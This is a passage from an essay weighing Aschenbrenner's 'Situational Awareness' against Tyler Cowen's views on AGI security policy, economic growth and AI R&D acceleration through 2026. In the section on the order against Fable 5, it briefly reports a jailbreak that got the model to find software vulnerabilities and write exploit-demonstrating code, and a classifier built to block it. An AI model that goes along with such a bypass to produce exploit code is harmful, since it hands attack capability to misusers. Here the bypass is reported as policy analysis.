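Within weeks of the essay, critics argued that its security framing helps create the race it describes. Once officials see AGI as a matter of national survival, a pause or a joint international project starts to look like surrender, and the country may race even when no rival is close. Precedents include the Manhattan Project, which continued after the Allies learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and American fears in the late 1950s of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist. The critics also complained that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause almost without argument.

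Aschenbrenner's essay probably helped spread the idea of a government AGI project. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a programme, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, but it reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. But the rivalry between the United States and China over AI is older than the essay, since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

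Aschenbrenner replies that China will notice the power of AGI whatever he writes, and that diplomacy will work better from a position of strength. In *Situational Awareness* he proposes an alliance of democracies modelled on the secret Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear work. If other countries, including non-democracies, gave up their own superintelligence projects, the allies would offer them a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against them. He hopes this would weaken the incentive to race. But China would have to trust an American promise and accept permanent second place, and it has little reason to do so while it thinks it can catch up.

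Aschenbrenner's claim to be only forecasting is a poor defence, because he wrote for people who could act on the forecast and urged them to act early. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare objected that an AI race has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks too easily for anyone to stay far ahead. Cowen agrees about the leaks, but he thinks the competition was coming anyway. He expects the United States and China to cooperate mainly against terrorists and smaller troublemakers, much as America worked with the Soviet Union against Hitler, which would still leave two armed rivals building AI as fast as they could.

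### Whether AGI is more like a bomb or electricity

In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (July 2024), Maxwell Tabarrok accepted that investment would soar, that it would produce AGI and that AGI would be essential to military competition, but he denied that a government takeover follows. He argued that every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet there was never a Manhattan Project for electricity. Armed forces also buy steel, explosives and computing, and they keep secret only the last few steps that turn these into weapons. Tabarrok regards nuclear weapons as the exception.

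The comparison depends on how much work remains between a finished model and a military use. Tabarrok expected a lot, citing Aschenbrenner's figures. GPT-4 solved about 2% of a set of real software problems, while Devin, a product that adds tools and supporting software to a model, solved 14–23%. If the additions make that much difference, a government can keep its own additions secret and leave the model in private hands.

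A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* defended Aschenbrenner by asking which step the United States could stop China from reproducing. The commenter doubted it was the supporting software, because their own start-up had built a good version with a few engineers in a few months. They argued that the hard parts are the chips and a training cluster costing around $100 billion. A rival that stole the weights could skip both, so the commenter concluded that the government would have to be closely involved in protecting the weights.

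In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the commenter has the better argument, because a model that can work as a remote colleague already has most of the useful additions built in. But the argument supports strict security more than state control, since private companies already build bombers and submarines whose designs the government protects.

### The order against Fable 5

Events in June 2026 tested some of this. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI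 Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note, describes the order as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

Cowen wrote in The Free Press that "a new line has been crossed", and that such a move could cripple AI progress in the United States and around the world. He disclosed that he is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. Officials believed that users had partly "jailbroken" Fable 5, or found a way around its safeguards, and claimed that Anthropic was unwilling to apply the necessary patches. Cowen called the danger debatable and reported that the company denied any jailbreak had occurred.

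Cowen's board seat may have biased his criticism of the order, which was against a company he advises, but it doesn't explain his general position. In 2023 he argued that slowing AI would damage national security, and in October 2025 he wrote a column against President Trump's attempts to control big companies, including Intel and mining companies.

The two sides never agreed on what had gone wrong. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic called this bypass minor. It found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7,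 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If that is right, the order withheld very little that foreign attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

The government allowed a group of US organizations to use Mythos again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless coding work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, computing power for testing, and help with a voluntary standard for the industry.

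The order lasted 18 days, too short to cripple much. Cowen's worry about what the order might lead to is better supported. Bove noted that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, still faced the risk that the government could switch off its models whenever it saw fit.

### How far Washington had moved by late 2026

Policy changed quickly. On 2 June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson wrote in a Hoover Institution paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), that neither the race between AI companies nor the race between the superpowers was regulated in any meaningful sense. An executive order on the security of advanced AI came out the same day. Three days later Trump said he was open to the government owning part of AI companies, which he described as "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).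 Besides the Fable order, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* describes a swing that summer from a hands-off approach to limits on model releases.

Most of these steps concern who may use a finished model. The Project would also put the state in charge of building one, and by late 2026 that had not happened. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing to go public that summer, not merging. On 30 October, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) was still arguing that the government should nationalize them. The recommendations that the House Homeland Security Committee published in November come under five headings, which include an American alternative to cheap Chinese models and penalties for illicit copying,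 but not a state takeover.

The Fable order most resembled The Project in its effect on Anthropic's staff, because the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Aschenbrenner expects the state to decide who may work with the most advanced models, and under the order the government briefly did some of this at Anthropic, based on nationality.

Aschenbrenner was right that officials would treat leading models as a security matter by 2026, and he had suggested fear of hacking as one of the triggers. His dates for The Project run to 2028, so its absence in 2026 doesn't refute him. Cowen can point out that the government got new safeguards and early access from a company that stayed private. But it got them after shutting down the company's best product. A stolen model or a serious attack would give officials a much stronger reason to ask for more.

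## How soon AGI comes and how much it raises growth

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence could raise economic growth to 30% a year or more, perhaps with several doublings of the economy in a single year. He thought a rise from 2% to only 2.5% was unlikely. Cowen expects AI to raise US growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. An economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in less than three years at 30%. The two men disagree much less about how quickly AI itself improves.

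### From automated research to robot factories

Aschenbrenner expects growth to take off after the intelligence explosion, when superintelligent systems move on from AI research to other fields. He thinks robotics is mainly a software problem, so he expects these systems to solve it and robots to take over the factories. Today, a country that keeps building factories runs short of workers, so each extra factory adds less output. If robots can do the work and build more robots, that shortage disappears. Aschenbrenner points out that growth has jumped before. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled every 860 years under farming but every 15 years in the industrial era.

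Economists usually object that when machines do most of a job, the remaining work limits how fast output can grow. Aschenbrenner accepts this. Automating 80% of the work people did in 1800 produced neither explosive growth nor mass unemployment, because people moved to the other 20%. He answers that an intelligence explosion requires full automation of only one small occupation, AI research, and can happen while people still go to human barbers. This is a good defence of fast progress in AI, but not of fast growth in the whole economy, which includes services such as haircuts. He allows that regulations might stop AI from replacing doctors and lawyers and that society might resist robot factories, which would slow GDP growth. He expects an industrial explosion only where people remove such barriers, as military competition might force them to do.

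A different objection is that ideas get harder to find, so a huge research effort might only keep progress going at its old rate. Aschenbrenner answers with a rough calculation. Algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, or 100-fold in four years, while a leading laboratory's research staff had grown perhaps tenfold over four years. If ten times the researchers bring 100 times the progress, each round of automated research can add more research effort than the next round needs. But computing power for training had been growing about as fast as algorithms were improving, so some of the progress probably came from having more chips for experiments, which automated researchers wouldn't supply. Aschenbrenner also argues, more cautiously, that a millionfold jump in research effort would produce a large one-off gain even if the process then petered out.

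Aschenbrenner gives dates for a slower scenario, in which parts of the researcher's job take longer to automate. In 2026 or 2027, AI that can nearly replace an engineer speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times. The speedup grows to 3 times or more a year later and reaches 10 times in 2028 or 2029.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

Cowen set out his view later in 2024, when Patel interviewed him at the Progress Conference, though he wasn't reviewing the essay. Patel asked why AI wouldn't cause growth of 20% a year or more, and Cowen said he thought it would add "something like half a percentage point a year". In Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a 2026 podcast with Joel Hellermark, the software company's founder, Cowen explained that the half point comes on top of the normal growth rate. He was not predicting total growth of 0.5%, or a rate that rises by half a point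 every year.

His main reason is that government, healthcare, education and non-profits make up about half of the US economy, and he expects them to use AI badly. He thinks replacing the organizations that fail to use it will take around 30 years. He also cites cost disease, in which services that can't raise their productivity become more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. Patel objected that AI could give every barbershop a thousand times the workers. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a more general problem. When one input becomes plentiful, the other inputs limit output more, and adding more of the plentiful one helps less. He said most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, but not because of a shortage of intelligence. AI might cut the time to develop a drug from 20 years to 10, but the drug would still have to go through clinical trials and regulators.

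Patel also challenged the estimate by asking what would happen if the world's population doubled. Cowen said he wasn't sure the growth rate would noticeably change. This is hard to accept for total output, since twice as many workers would produce much more even without new ideas, but it is more plausible for output per person. When Patel pointed to China's decades of growth at about 10%, Cowen answered that China had started from an income of around $200 per person. That is a fair reply, because a poor country can copy what richer ones already know, while the United States would need new technology to grow as fast.

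Cowen also noted that interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal", so investors were not expecting explosive growth. Aschenbrenner agreed in the essay that barely anyone was pricing it in, but took this as a sign that investors were wrong. Cowen's rule was to trust AI experts about AI, and experts on the spread of technology about how quickly AI would spread.

Cowen told Patel that an extra half a percentage point of annual growth would transform the world over 30 to 40 years. The arithmetic doesn't support this, since growing at 2.5% instead of 2% makes the economy only about 16% larger after 30 years and 22% larger after 40 than it would otherwise be. He gave Sana a better argument, which is that growth figures miss much of what a radical technology does. If AI cures pancreatic cancer, the price of a cure falls from infinity to some finite sum, and no statistician can turn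 that into a sensible growth rate. He thinks each year will feel fairly normal, but that people looking back after 30 years will see how different the world has become. This makes his forecast more coherent but harder to test, because normal growth figures would be consistent with either a transformed world or an AI boom that had little effect.

### What bottlenecks allow

How much AI can raise growth depends heavily on the share of work it can take over, as a simple calculation shows (it is neither Cowen's nor Aschenbrenner's). Suppose making something takes 100 hours, and AI reduces 20 of those hours to nothing without changing the other 80. The same labour can then produce at most 100/80, or 1.25, times as much, a gain of 25%, however capable the AI is. Spread over 20 years, that is about 1.1% a year. In general, if AI eliminates a share *s* of production time, output can rise to at most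 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level.

| Share of production time that becomes instant | Output compared with before, at most | Growth from this alone over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.1% a year |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% a year |
| 80% | 5 times | 8.4% a year |
| 90% | 10 times | 12.2% a year |
| 99% | 100 times | 25.9% a year |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few percent of work. Going from 90% to 99% raises the limit on output tenfold, because the work left for people shrinks from 10 hours in every 100 to one. Growth of 30% a year for 20 years would require AI to take over about 99.5% of production time. This is why robotics is so important to Aschenbrenner's forecast, and why continuing to rely on human nannies and lawyers would limit growth more than it first appears.

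The table also poses a problem for Cowen's estimate, because his half a point corresponds to a share of only about 10%. If half the economy were slow and AI could do everything in the other half, output would double, adding 3.5% a year. So slow institutions alone can't explain his estimate. It also requires AI to spread slowly in the rest of the economy, which he does argue. He told Sana that few sectors apart from coding are free of bottlenecks, and that companies will find it very hard to tell a 40-year-old employee to relearn the whole job. He also noted that better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a point between 1995 and 1998. That shows half a point is achievable, but not that a much more capable technology would add no more.

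The calculation assumes that nobody can substitute cheap tasks for expensive ones. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that this assumption is too strict, at least for software. Thomas Kwa of METR analyzed the company's report that its code output had risen eightfold. If researchers had spent half their time coding and the rest of their work were a strict bottleneck, it would have made sense for them to produce only twice as much code. Under a standard assumption that coding can partly substitute for other work, an eightfold rise makes each researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and the extra code may be worth less, for instance if teams use it to test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Still, people reorganize their work around whatever becomes cheap, and in a whole economy they would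 also invent new products.

### Mowshowitz's replies

Zvi Mowshowitz thought Cowen greatly underrated what a vast supply of intelligence would do. He accused Cowen of a "Lump of Intelligence" fallacy, named after the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do. He argued that there would be new uses for more intelligence, and that some of it would go into getting around the bottlenecks. He could make sense of the interview with Patel only by imagining that AI progress fizzles out before superintelligence.

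Cowen's best available answer is that societies already waste much of the intelligence they have. A thousand brilliant plans for a state university won't change its curriculum if a committee rejects them all, and AI may increase resistance to change. Cowen told Patel that humans were the bottleneck, and that many would oppose AI simply because they had prepared their children for a different world.

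This answer is weaker where newcomers can bypass incumbents. Cowen agrees that start-ups will have to displace many old institutions, and says this can take a generation, but that estimate comes from start-ups with human founders and staff. When Hellermark asked whether AI agents could remove the human bottleneck, Cowen said they would in some sectors, but not in most of the economy for the next 20 or 30 years. His forecast depends heavily on this assumption, and he supports it with historical comparisons such as electricity, which took about 40 years to spread. The comparison may not hold, because no earlier technology could do the work of adopting itself.

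Mowshowitz also argued that AI strong enough to decide who holds power in the world is hard to reconcile with such modest growth. Cowen doubts that an AI lead would be decisive for long, and he can also reply that military power and GDP don't have to rise together. Nuclear weapons transformed world politics without much effect on growth rates, and an army can adopt a new weapon long before hospitals reorganize. This reply is strong for cyberattacks, which need few people and little equipment, but weak for Aschenbrenner's robot armies, because a country that could build them in such numbers could also build other things, which would raise its GDP.

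### AI progress by late 2026

Cowen's doubts about growth mostly don't come from doubts about AI's abilities. In 2024 he told Patel that AI had advanced faster than he had expected, and in 2025 he said that AGI by the original definition had already arrived. Aschenbrenner's test, whether AI can do an AI researcher's job, is harder to pass. In August 2024, Trent Kannegieter questioned the assumptions behind AGI by 2027. His caution was reasonable, because even the best AI tools then failed most real software problems. AI now does much of the coding at the leading laboratories, which makes Aschenbrenner's date look a good deal more plausible.

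Cowen welcomed that change in February 2026. In *An AI Breakthrough that Will Go Down in History* (2026), a column for The Free Press, he wrote that AI had done much of the programming behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February. OpenAI had replaced its previous Codex model in less than two months, where gaps of six months or a year had been common. He imagined monthly updates and concluded, in the passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026), that the pace of improvement might become five to ten times higher. The upper figure matches Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration, but Cowen was counting releases, and monthly releases may be small. He also expected human guidance, legal approval, safety testing, energy and computing costs to slow the pace.

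METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best measurement so far. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), growth in computing power did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

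A doubling in late 2026 matches the top of Aschenbrenner's range of 1.5 to 2 times for 2026 or 2027. That is a striking success for a forecast made in June 2024, although he predicted the speed of research and METR measured the improvement of one company's models. Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Such reasoning is a form of the unhobbling Aschenbrenner described.

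What happens next is much less clear. METR's Ajeya Cotra pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if each speed-up brings on another, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and the parts of research that need judgement may be the slow remaining work that Aschenbrenner himself worried about. A doubling is also well short of the tenfold speed-up that his intelligence explosion depends on.

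### Growth and productivity in 2026

Faster AI progress has barely changed Cowen's growth forecast. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that at a conference in New York in May 2026 he still expected growth of 2.5%, and said that 40% to 50% of the US economy would be "very slow to adjust". Keeping the same number for two years is consistent with his theory, in which the quality of AI is not what limits growth. The theory also implies that no advance in AI, however large, would count against it unless people put that advance to use.

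Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the long-run American average. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and it would take years of data to distinguish an extra half a percentage point of growth from ordinary variation. The economist John Cochrane said on a Cato Institute podcast that he saw AI everywhere except in the statistics for productivity and jobs.

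These figures fit Cowen's forecast so far, but they don't refute Aschenbrenner's, because he expects explosive growth to follow superintelligence, around 2030 or later. The results of Aschenbrenner's investment fund don't show which forecast is right either, because its gains, and its losses in July 2026, depended on what it paid for its holdings and when, as well as on whether the essay was right.

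In July 2026 Cowen signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and "over a vastly shorter time frame". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) released it with more than 200 signatures. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes its broad support to its short, vague wording. Cowen had told Sana that electricity was perhaps a better comparison than the Industrial Revolution, so the statement allows for a bigger change than he predicts. But it says only that this "could" happen and gives no growth rate, so signing it is compatible with a best guess of half a point, provided Cowen gives some weight to much faster growth.

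Cowen told Sana that he would raise his estimate immediately if inefficient institutions rushed to build AI into their work. He said there was "no logical barrier" to their doing so, but he thought it highly unlikely.
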